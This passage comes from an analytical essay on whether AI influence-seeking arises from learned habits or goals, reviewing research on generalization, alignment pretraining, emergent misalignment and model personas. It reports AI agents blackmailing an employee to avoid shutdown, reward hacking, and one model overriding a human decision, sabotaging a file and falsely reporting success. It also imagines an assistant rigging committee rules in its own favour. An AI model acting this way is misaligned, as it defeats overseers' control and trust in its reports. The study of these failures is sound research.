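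Wang and colleagues then separated the two kinds of novelty in one experiment. Each model had to work out a linear rule from examples and report the result with an arbitrary label, and a number *s* determined which labels were in use. One model was trained with *s* between 100 and 200, another with *s* between 100 and 1,000, and a third with *s* between 100 and 2,000. In the test, *s* was between 3,000 and 3,100, so the labels were new to all three. Only the model trained on the widest range did well. But when they replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one, the widest range no longer helped, even though the correct label appeared among the examples.

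So training on varied labels helped a model handle new labels but not new rules. For the purchasing assistant, the names of committees and products are like labels, and the relation between information and decisions is like the rule. Broad training should therefore help it handle an unfamiliar committee. But if a company started choosing its suppliers by lottery, whoever decides which suppliers can enter would have the influence, and good reports about the entrants would have no effect. An assistant with the old habit might keep trying to get its reports read. This prediction could fail, as the triviality charge requires.

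Wang and colleagues saw something similar in Llama-3-8B, a language model from 2024. They gave it examples in which the answer was, for instance, a word's opposite spelled backwards. The model more often spelled the original word backwards, which is a more common exercise. Much stronger models exist now, so the size of the effect means little, but the kind of error is instructive. The model still answered when the task was unfamiliar, but it gave the answer to a similar, familiar task.

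### A rule or a set of associations

A model can also pass a test on new cases without having learned the relation being tested. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied this with patterns of made-up words. If the example is "dax wug wug" (ABB), followed by "fep zib", the model should answer "zib". If the example is "dax wug dax" (ABA), it should answer "fep".

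To test whether a model used the rule, Li and Webb edited its internal encoding of the example without changing the example's words. They subtracted the average encoding for one pattern and added the average for the other. A model that relies on an abstract rule should then give the answer that fits the other pattern. They measured the share of cases in which this happened, which they called the flip rate, in models trained on more or less varied material.

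| Training material | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 different words, 2 rules | 0% |
| 100 different words, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 different words, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 or more different words, 2 rules | close to 100% |

The models with 100 words and two rules answered new examples correctly despite their low flip rate, so they had learned some other way to get the answer. Li and Webb think it used simple statistics about the words. With much more training, even the models with small vocabularies eventually switched to the rule.

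In another version, some words appeared in training only in the A role and others only in the B role. When every word had a fixed role, the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to near zero, yet the models still scored almost perfectly on ordinary tests. When Li and Webb then swapped the roles, models that had learned from 100 words with fixed roles failed, because the associations they relied on now led to the wrong answer. Models with larger vocabularies handled the swap. Networks without attention, the component that lets transformers relate words to one another, showed much the same pattern, so the variety of the data seems to matter more here than the design of the network.

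Human text also has fixed roles. Ministers, owners and ambitious deputies seek influence, while clerks and helpful software mostly serve. A model could learn which characters seek influence instead of which situations offer it, and it would then treat a purchasing assistant as a clerk. Text with enough scheming clerks and self-effacing ministers would make that shortcut less reliable. This is a good reason to think that breadth matters to the habit explanation, but volume alone isn't enough. A billion more stories in which the same sorts of people seek power would strengthen the association without teaching the model to recognize situations that offer influence. Li and Webb's results are only weak evidence about office politics, because their models were small, their tasks were artificial and used made-up words, and the models developed only some of the mechanisms for abstract rules that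 earlier work had found in large language models.

Researchers have disagreed over whether large models reason by analogy. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did about as well as university students, or better, on puzzles such as "if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave GPT models similar puzzles with a shuffled alphabet and told them the new order. The models did much worse, while people did nearly as well as before. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models relied on having seen the ordinary alphabet so often in text. Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting along an unfamiliar sequence, and that GPT-4 did well once it could write and run code to do the counting.

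In terms of the defender's four claims, Lewis and Mitchell found a failure of abstraction, and Webb's side found a failure of execution. Li and Webb still describe the debate as open, though much of it now concerns the mechanisms inside models. They build on work from 2025 that found components in large language models that convert words into abstract roles. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are long outdated, so we can infer little about current systems from their scores. The distinction between abstraction and execution is still useful, because an assistant that recognised the committee as an opening but then confused two approval procedures would gain no more influence than one that recognised nothing.

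### Image recognition without the sketches

The most direct test of what happens when a supposed source is removed comes from image recognition. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions, does unusually well on kinds of pictures for which earlier models needed special training, such as sketches. One explanation is that the hundreds of millions of web images it trained on already include pictures much like those in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tests this explanation.

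The experimenters first chose a measure of similarity, the distance between images in a separately trained version of CLIP. Accuracy rose with similarity, from 35 per cent for test sketches with no close counterpart in the training set to as much as 69 per cent for sketches with a near-exact copy there. For each test sketch, they then found the closest picture in ImageNet, a smaller and older collection that consists mostly of photographs, and removed every web image that was closer to the sketch than that picture. This removed about 8.3 million of the 201 million images, and they trained CLIP again from the beginning on the rest.

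Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent, while models trained on ImageNet alone would have been expected to reach only about 14 per cent. Close resemblance to particular training images therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's success, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that the scale and variety of the data had taught it more general features. Taken alone, this result would seem to strongly support the case for habits, because it suggests that a model would still know what to do with a data committee even if every account of one were removed from its training data.

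But the 2023 experiment left many sketches in the training data. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the closest sketches of dogs were removed, but sketches of cats and chairs remained. The same group addressed this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled thousands of images by hand and trained classifiers to tell photographs from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art. The earlier training data still contained at least 11 million renditions, even after close matches for six test sets had been removed.

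With the classifiers they built a training set of 57 million photographs and no renditions, apart from the classifiers' rare mistakes. They compared it with two other sets of the same size, and cleaned up the tests as well. The accuracy of the resulting models was:

| 57 million training images | On photographs | On renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
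| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Leaving renditions out of training cut accuracy on them by more than half. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs didn't make up for the missing renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say the result directly challenges their earlier paper.

The two experiments are compatible if we distinguish particular cases from kinds of case. CLIP needed training on sketches, though not on a sketch of the particular dog it was shown, or perhaps of any dog. The group also found that a model which had already seen many photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, so knowledge of one kind of picture helped it learn the other. And 17.8 per cent is still much better than guessing among hundreds of categories.

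The wording of the coverage claim therefore matters for influence-seeking. A model probably doesn't need to have read about a data-access committee if its training includes many ways people gained a say by supplying information. If its training includes none of these, other text about ambition may help only a little. The forty identical copies may be in that position. A test of the habit explanation could mislead for the same reason. A researcher who removed the closest stories and found no change might conclude that the model has a general goal, when less similar stories of the same kind were still supporting the habit.

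### Finding the text behind an answer

Researchers could name the kind of picture they wanted to remove. It is much harder to say which of a trillion words taught a model how people gain influence over committees. The influence functions that Grosse and colleagues used on the shutdown conversation are meant to help with this. Here "influence" means a text's effect on a model's output, not power over people.

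The estimates are rough. They rest on assumptions about training that neural networks usually violate, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that the estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when someone changes the data. *LoRIF* (2026) measured this gap by training a small model 2,550 times, usually with one training example left out. For one common method, the correlation between the estimated and true effects of leaving an example out was about 0.36. This is a hard test, because removing one example out of a thousand changes very little.

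The influence of a group of texts is easier to check. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed all the sentences they could find that showed a particular point of grammar and trained a second model without them. For the cases that only the model trained on all the text got right, they checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. For sentences like "there are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten top-ranked texts were of the right type. The figure was at most 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself" and 35 per cent for facts about the world.

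Many of the other texts were relevant less directly. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can support "the boy hurt himself", since both link a word back to the boy. The results for facts were less encouraging. When a model trained on Wikipedia had to connect two things, such as Paris and France, two-thirds of the top texts mentioned only one of them. An investigator who traced the committee draft in this way might find a list of documents that mention committees.

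Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, combined the estimates with retraining. For each of 15 points of grammar, they set aside the sentences that directly showed it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5 per cent of the training text), and trained the model again. As a control, they removed the same number of random sentences, matched for length and word frequency.

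Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more in all 15 cases and for all five starting models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12, and the largest losses were mostly where the models had been weak to begin with. Removing the sentences behind one point of grammar lowered accuracy on that point by a median of 11.4 percentage points, and on the others by 0.3. The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than random ones did, but they at least partly met the structural conditions for the construction at a median of 4.7 times the random rate.

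This supports abstraction more strongly than Grosse and colleagues' evidence does, because Dai and colleagues changed the training text and saw the behaviour change. The models had learned a pattern partly from sentences that shared some of its structure but didn't contain it. However, Sindlinger and colleagues describe a contrary result from Oba and others, whose models learned how to use a nonsense word from direct examples but not from indirect ones. All of this work used small models, and it studied grammar, whose structure linguists have described in detail. Someone would have to write a similar description of the ways people gain influence before studying them in the same way.

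Grammar may also be too narrow a comparison, since dealing with a committee takes several steps. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) applied influence functions to models with up to 35 billion parameters. Answers to factual questions depended heavily on particular documents. Answers to reasoning problems drew a little from each of many documents, and problems that called for the same procedure tended to draw on the same documents. If models learn to gain influence the way they learn to calculate a slope, the source will be thousands of examples of how to gain influence, each with a small effect. That would fit the habit explanation well, but the source would be very difficult to remove.

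### Practice in many environments

The defender's case for coverage also relies on reinforcement learning. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early test called Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. A program generates new levels for each game, so experimenters can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Agents that trained on a few hundred levels did much better on those than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In a variant where the levels always came in the same order, agents seemed to make good progress but had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

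*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that different levels of a Procgen game look different but share important structure, so Procgen mainly tests surface novelty. Recent work with language models varies the tasks themselves. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments, each a program that generates problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or solving a sudoku, and checks the answers. They kept 50 environments for testing and trained models on up to 256 others. The more environments a model trained on, the better it did on the 50 it had never practised. Training on all 400 also raised one small model's average on six outside tests of reasoning by 3.4 percentage points, while continuing its original training with over three times the computing power raised it by 0.5.

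Combining environments can be a better way to add breadth than adding more of the same sort. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) started with 300 environments and joined them so that the output of one became the input of the next. In some of the combined problems, the model had to work out which steps to use and in what order. With the same amount of training, separate environments raised one model's average on six unfamiliar tests from 48.2 to 48.8, and combined ones raised it to 51.3. A second model improved from 58.8 to 60.1 with separate environments and to 61.1 with combined ones. Combinations of 50 environments worked about as well as 300 separate ones.

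This fits Cosmides and Tooby's suggestion that a new situation can be a new arrangement of familiar elements. Practice at arranging elements seems to help more than encountering additional ones one at a time. Two other results provide similar but less clear evidence. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), training on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds improved a model's mathematics more than training on 25,000 real programming problems. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that performance on unfamiliar tool-using tasks kept improving as the number of environments grew from 50 to 75 to 85, with a smaller gain in the last step. The paper interprets this as diminishing returns, but the last step also added fewer environments.

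These improvements are modest, and they mostly concern problems with answers that a program can check. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three meanings of "scaling environments": more attempts in the same world, more tasks under the same rules, and worlds with different rules. It argues that only the last prepares an agent for a change in the rules, and that language agents often perform much worse when the rules change. A new institution can change the rules in this sense, because it alters what an action leads to. For example, a report that used to settle a purchase may now go to an appeals panel that does not read it.

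### Being able to exploit an opening and doing it

The evidence on competence favours the defender over the objector. Systems that learn from varied material can handle cases that were not in their training, sometimes ones quite far from any that were, and in these experiments they did not need a goal beyond the task to do so. The objector can still make the narrower claim that this ability weakens or fails when the relations themselves are new. Many openings probably combine old relations in new ways, and a system's success with those may depend on how much practice it has had with combinations.

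However, all these experiments measured whether a model gets something right. A model that has worked out the next word in an ABB pattern gives that word because that is the task. At the committee, an assistant that understands how information turns into influence can still write neutral rules. It can even warn the manager that an earlier draft gave one product too much influence, just as a lawyer who knows how to hide a self-serving clause is well placed to find one.

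One can keep the two apart with a simple product:

episodes = openings × share the system could exploit × share of those it does exploit

Suppose an assistant meets 10,000 openings a year, could exploit 20 per cent of them, and does exploit 1 per cent of those. That makes 20 episodes. If broader training raises the share it could exploit to 80 per cent and changes nothing else, there will be 80. But the same training may include many more examples of people declining such chances. If it also cuts the share of exploitable openings that the assistant does exploit to 0.1 per cent, there will be 8 episodes. If that share is zero, there will be none, however capable the assistant is. Accuracy on new tasks is evidence of how many openings an assistant could exploit, but it doesn't settle how often the assistant would exploit them.

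Training tasks that reward gaining influence, such as negotiation, are more likely than others to give a model both the ability to gain influence and a tendency to seek it. It is still an open question whether a model trained on them would try to get its way when asked only for a neutral set of rules.

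## Do patterns learned in training steer models in unfamiliar situations?

Activation is the claim that a familiar kind of opening triggers influence-seeking. A purchasing assistant that could exploit such an opening but writes neutral rules anyway is a counterexample. Experimenters can test the claim by changing the text or rewards a model learns from, putting the model in an unfamiliar situation, and checking whether its choices shift. Several groups have run such experiments since 2025, mostly to study misbehaviour in general, but many of their scenarios give an AI system a chance to gain or keep control over something.

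### What models read about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed only in their training text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI systems, including fiction about evil machines such as HAL 9000. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, lectures and film summaries, and they explained why the AI had not chosen the alternative.

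The experimenters then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad action. They had earlier written documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios but none for the other 1,503, which tested whether the effect would spread. They then gave all four models the same further training in conversation and safety and tested them again. The table shows the share of bad choices.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Matched scenarios | Unmatched scenarios | Matched, after further training |
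|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

A model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time, so a score of 45 per cent is weak evidence that ordinary text makes a model tend to misbehave. The model may have had no strong tendency either way. The scores of 9 and 6 per cent are much stronger evidence that training steers a model's choices, because they are far from chance and the effect extended to scenarios that had no matching documents.

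Bad patterns can spread too. In the table, the documents about bad behaviour made no difference in the unmatched scenarios. But Tice and colleagues also trained a model that read such documents only at the very end of pretraining, and it chose the bad action in 68 per cent of those scenarios. Further training reduced its rate of bad choices in the matched scenarios from 73.5 to 46 per cent, still above the 35 per cent of the model that had read ordinary text.

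Further training narrowed the gap between the models pretrained on ordinary text and those pretrained on text about good behaviour from 36 percentage points to 22. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, they scored 34 and 9 per cent respectively. Puzzlingly, the model given text about bad behaviour throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the one given ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. They didn't use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, now a large part of how developers train agents, so we can't tell whether the effects would survive it.

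Some of the scenarios are about influence. In one of the unmatched ones, an AI system helping to design the governance of a new research organisation notices that certain designs would give AI systems more authority and reduce human oversight. The bad choice is to recommend those designs and defend them purely as efficient, which is very close to what the purchasing assistant did. In others, an AI system can request far more computing power than its task needs, or enlarge the funds it manages to improve its standing among rival systems. However, the overall scores combine these scenarios with others about deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance.

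The test also describes the bad option in each question, so the model doesn't have to notice an opening or write a clause that a manager would accept. This makes the experiment a fairly clean test of activation, separate from recognition and execution. But a model that tends to choose the bad option when it is listed may not tend to think of it unprompted.

Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories improved the scores much less than the documents about high-stakes choices. The stories contained fewer words about what the AI did, and their settings were unlike the test. If small models can't transfer good conduct from an adventure story to a dispute over computing power, they probably can't transfer intrigue from a council office to a purchasing department either. Removing text about AI changed the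 scores even though nearly all the text about people remained. A model's behavior as an AI system may therefore depend heavily on text about AI systems, and much less on text about secretaries and civil servants. There is far less text about AI, but a good deal of it describes machines taking over.

### Gaps in safety training

The blackmail experiment that LawZero cites is one of a set of tests Anthropic published in 2025, in which AI agents faced ethical dilemmas. In this test, the agent learned that the employee about to shut it down was having an affair, and models from several companies sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. In other tests, the agent could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

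Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, asked why Claude models had behaved this way. They considered whether the company had rewarded such behaviour by accident or other training had caused it as a side effect, but they favour the explanation that safety training had left a gap. It had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, without the tools that agents use, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI system would act. This is close to the defender's account of the data committee, in which training doesn't cover the situation and the AI follows an old pattern.

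Claude Sonnet 4 often misbehaved in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research, but it misbehaved considerably more when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. The temptation was the same under every name, and a rule about sabotage should have applied regardless, so safety training had partly taught the model how a character called Claude behaves.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the amount of training data in tokens, the small pieces into which models split text, and averaged the misbehaviour rate over three of the tests.

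| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests in which the AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies in which it also explains its reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More near-copies with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

A simple account of habit doesn't easily explain the result for plain near-copies. If training attaches a response to a kind of situation, thousands of examples of the right response in almost the same situation should have worked very well. These examples may have taught the model little new because it had written the answers itself without special guidance. To get the answers with reasons, the experimenters gave the model instructions about honesty, openness and deference to people, then removed the instructions before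 training.

Training on advice conversations worked even though they were much less like the tests. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the AI talked the problem through. The AI had no tools and faced no temptation of its own. The quality of its answers mattered a great deal. When the experimenters left out a last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published account of the character it wants Claude to have, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. For the habit view, this means a model can carry a response over from advising someone else to acting itself. A model might then also learn influence-seeking from advice, such as the many online guides to office politics that tell people to volunteer to write the agenda.

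Training on near-copies also did not prevent misbehavior in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic used them to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the character they wanted and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described situations as ordinary as a difficult conversation. With a large set of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In further experiments with a smaller model, improvements from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

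All of these results come from Anthropic's own tests. Kutasov and colleagues infer that the bad behaviour most likely came from what the model had learned to expect of AI systems from science fiction, and they chose good stories as a remedy for bad ones. The remedy's success doesn't establish the cause, because good stories could correct the behaviour whatever caused it. A direct test would be to remove science fiction from the pretraining text and train the model again. The filter that Tice and colleagues used comes closest, but it also removed news and technical writing about AI, and their models were much smaller.

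The two groups also got different results from stories, which helped Anthropic's models but did little for those of Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models were more capable, and its stories described the characters' reasons and inner lives at length. Either difference could explain the results. If capability explains them, larger models may draw on a wider range of human text than the results for small ones suggest, and the civil servants would be relevant again. Kutasov and colleagues themselves say they don't know what such stories need to contain.

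### The same act with a different meaning

Two language models that learned to write the same words in response to similar requests often change in different ways. If training worked like habit in a rat, which attaches a movement to a situation, we would expect them to change in similar ways.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples in which an assistant writes insecure computer code without being asked to and without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a course on computer security.

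In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a technique. They put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each bad example in training and left it out afterwards. The resulting models still wrote insecure code but misbehaved much less elsewhere. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention any flaw in the code had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction mattered. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change the model as a whole.

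According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in November 2025 that emergent misalignment can also arise in reinforcement learning under realistic conditions. Their models had learned reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when extra documents in training broke the link between reward hacking and being bad.

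So whether a rewarded behavior spreads to new situations can depend on what it meant when the model learned it. For the assistant that scored better when other programs relied on its notes, the habit might not spread if its instructions had told it to coordinate the group through those notes, because the reliance would be part of its job. If it had instead pushed the other programs into relying on it unasked, the same reward might teach it what kind of colleague it is, which could affect what it writes for a committee. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, but it would be a small change to existing ones.

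A model's behaviour in new situations can depend on the wording and topic of its training examples as well as their meaning. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) re-examined models trained to write insecure code for supposedly educational purposes. GPT-4.1 trained this way gave almost no bad answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were bad when the questions included phrases like those in the training requests. GPT-4o, an older model, barely showed the effect. They also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. GPT-4o then gave no bad answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were bad when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

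Some triggers were barely related in meaning to the training instruction. After training with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", models sometimes slipped into the bad character when told never to adopt unexpected characters. One would expect this from a system that sorts situations partly by their wording. If influence-seeking worked like this, an assistant could pass every general test and still write itself into the rules whenever a request looked like tasks it had once been rewarded for.

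The original contrast doesn't always hold either. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) repeated the comparison with a model of 14 billion parameters. The model gave bad answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on plain insecure code, and 4.5 to 8 per cent of the time after training on the educational version, the opposite of the expected pattern. A more sensitive measure, of how the first step of training would shift the model's probabilities, did show a small difference in the expected direction. The effect of meaning is still well supported in larger models.

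### Characters inside a model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation for many of these results. To predict text, a model has to work out what the people in it want. In their example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A model can't continue the story sensibly without some grasp of David's ambition. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with.

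Training then acts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. A simple way to express this is

odds after = odds before × (chance that a malicious character would do this ÷ chance that a helpful one would)

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the Assistant is malicious, and a malicious character is 20 times as likely as a helpful one to write code with security flaws that nobody asked for. After one example of such code, the odds are 20 to 99, or about 17 per cent. After two, they are 400 to 99, or about 80 per cent. If the user asked for the flaws, a helpful character is just as likely to supply them, so the odds don't change. Real training isn't this tidy, and Marks and colleagues think the idea is too strong if taken literally, but the calculation shows how the same code could have such different effects depending on whether the user asked for the flaws.

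Nadaf's experiment gives this account some direct support. Before training the model on bad examples, Nadaf compared its internal activity when it read the same text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. The activity differed along a few directions that were similar across medicine, finance, sport and code. Blocking those directions during training on bad examples cut bad answers from 27.7 per cent to none, and adding them to the original model produced bad answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. So the pattern existed before the narrow training, which activated it. But the evidence comes from one model, and the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have interfered with learning more generally.

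For influence-seeking, the persona account changes what one should count. The number of situations in human text that resemble the data committee matters less than which character the model takes itself to be playing there. The chance that it will exploit an opening is

P(exploit) = Σ P(character | context) × P(exploit | character)

In one context, a model might have a 2 per cent chance of acting as an ambitious official, who would exploit the opening 60 per cent of the time, and a 98 per cent chance of acting as a conscientious assistant, who would do so 0.1 per cent of the time. The total chance that it exploits the opening is then about 1.3 per cent. If the manager's message reads like a boardroom drama and raises the chance of the ambitious official to 20 per cent, the total rises to about 12 per cent. Whether the model defers or seeks influence therefore depends largely on which character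 the context evokes.

### Whose goals are they?

Marks and colleagues point out that it can make sense to say a character has goals even if it would be misleading to say the model simulating it does. The model can write the next move for David, who wants the job, without wanting anything itself. In one version of this view, they compare the model to an operating system or the laws of physics, which make a person's plans possible without having plans of their own.

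Influence-seeking produced in this way probably still involves a goal. Suppose the manager's request leads the model to simulate an ambitious official. To do this well, the model has to stop focusing on the committee once the committee loses its power, and look for another route when the legal department strikes out a clause, as an ambitious official would. Such behaviour is goal-directed, not habitual. The company receives the same self-serving rules even if the goal belongs to the simulated character. The objector can therefore say that exploiting the new opening required a goal.

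The defender can still argue that the model adopts the character of an ambitious official by habit, because the context resembles others in which such people appeared. The model doesn't have to work out that the character would bring it influence. Selection would then have produced the habit of adopting characters, and the planning would come from the characters. This explanation answers Soares's point about obstacles better than habit alone does, and it doesn't require a goal that lasts from one conversation to the next. But the defender has to give up the claim that influence-seeking needs no representation of influence, because the character has one.

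If a model borrows a goal from a character it is playing, how far it could pursue that goal depends on how long the character lasts. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, drifted from its Assistant character while talking to a simulated user in distress, and ended up encouraging thoughts of suicide. If the character of an ambitious official can fade in the same way, the model may abandon a scheme that needs weeks of work before finishing it. An instruction that stays in the model's context gives it a steadier goal, but that goal belongs to the user.

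Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility they call the router view, which fits the goal-free view much better. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to switch to whichever character a particular user finds engaging, even though none of the characters cares about engagement. If the reward were for reliance instead, the system would gain influence through a series of characters who don't want influence. But Marks and colleagues expect such a switching mechanism to be simple, so they think it may not work well in situations far from those it was trained on. The objection from novelty would then apply to the one part of the system that seeks influence.

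There is also evidence that trained models are more than neutral simulators. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss decided the model's next task. Heads meant a puzzle about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Across many variations, the version that had only been pretrained was typically close to even. A model that merely predicted the user's words should also have been close to even. The Assistant's preferences had affected text in the user's voice in a way that would give the Assistant the task it preferred, which is influence on a very small scale.

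Marks and colleagues don't think this settles the matter, since the Assistant's traits might leak into everything the model writes, or the model itself might have taken on the preferences. A reader commenting on Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* argued that reinforcement learning on agent tasks pushes models beyond simulation, because they see the results of their own actions and develop something like a self. If so, the persona account may describe today's models less well than those of a few years ago. Marks and colleagues say they saw no such decline during 2025, when developers considerably expanded this kind of training.

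### Values or habits

The same experiments may instead show that text teaches models values. On this reading, the model in *Teaching Claude Why* learned that using someone's secrets against them is wrong and applied this to a case it hadn't seen, rather than just learning to refuse when a message mentions an affair and a shutdown. That would explain why reasons worked better than examples, and why advice to other people changed what the model did itself. A value in this sense needn't be a goal. For example, a person who won't read other people's letters isn't trying to reduce the number of letters that get opened in the world.

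If text can teach a model values, it can teach values that lead the model to seek influence. A model might come to hold that AI systems deserve a say in decisions, or that it should step in when people are making a mistake. It would then seek influence for a reason, and stop when that reason no longer applied.

Several findings fit this reading poorly. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under other names, although a value should hold whatever the AI is called. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and that this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, documents about good behaviour lowered scores for manipulativeness and callousness on a personality test but hardly changed the broader traits. These findings don't rule out values that belong to a character and disappear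 with it. The Center on Long-Term Risk loosely defines a persona as a collection of correlated propensities, which covers both values and habits.

Habit could also explain why including reasons had an effect. The reasons in Anthropic's examples were part of the visible answer, so training on them could have taught the model to write out the considerations before acting. Once it has written that blackmail would betray someone's trust, refusing is the most natural continuation. This habit of deliberating could produce behavior that looks a lot like the result of a value.

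Newer tests show how hard the two are to separate. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures after Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. The project lead has overruled the agent and limited where it can post messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced a crucial file with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. Most of the other 11 models also interfered in some runs, but they told the team every time except in one run by Kimi K2.6.

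Taking a decision away from the people in charge of it is a form of influence-seeking, and the scenario is so unusual that few texts are likely to have described anything like it. Many of the models treated the welfare of another AI system as a reason to act, which supports the view that they acted on values. But Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary work. The agent also began by reading a record of its own earlier objections and the lead's refusals. A model might therefore have resisted because it cared about the experiment, or only because it was continuing the story of a colleague who had already objected twice.

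## How to tell a habit from a goal in a language model

Researchers can't tell from the transcript of a single run whether a model acted to bring about an outcome or continued a familiar story. They can learn more by telling the model something new and checking whether its behaviour changes to fit. Someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that regular stretching prevents it will start to stretch. Abel and Ho (2026) use this example in *The syntax and semantics of goals* to show that goals combine with new knowledge, which they call perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Researchers can run the same kind of test on the purchasing assistant that wrote its own reports into the data committee's rules.

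### Four changes to the committee case

Suppose the assistant has a goal of gaining influence, and the clause that favours its reports has a 60 per cent chance of making the committee depend on them. If that dependence is worth 10 to the assistant and the risk of annoying the manager subtracts 1, the clause scores 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. Neutral rules score 0, so an assistant planning for that goal writes the clause. An assistant with only a habit writes it without calculating any of this, because the request is similar enough to earlier cases.

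If the company decides never to act on the committee's advice, the committee's dependence has no value and the clause scores −1. The planner then leaves the clause out, but a model acting from habit still includes it.

If the legal department bans rules that name a product, the usual way of creating dependence no longer works. A planner compares the alternatives and might find that a report template suited only to its own format has a 30 per cent chance of creating the same dependence. That option scores 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, so the planner designs the template. An assistant with a habit writes the banned clause anyway and looks for another way only after someone strikes it out.

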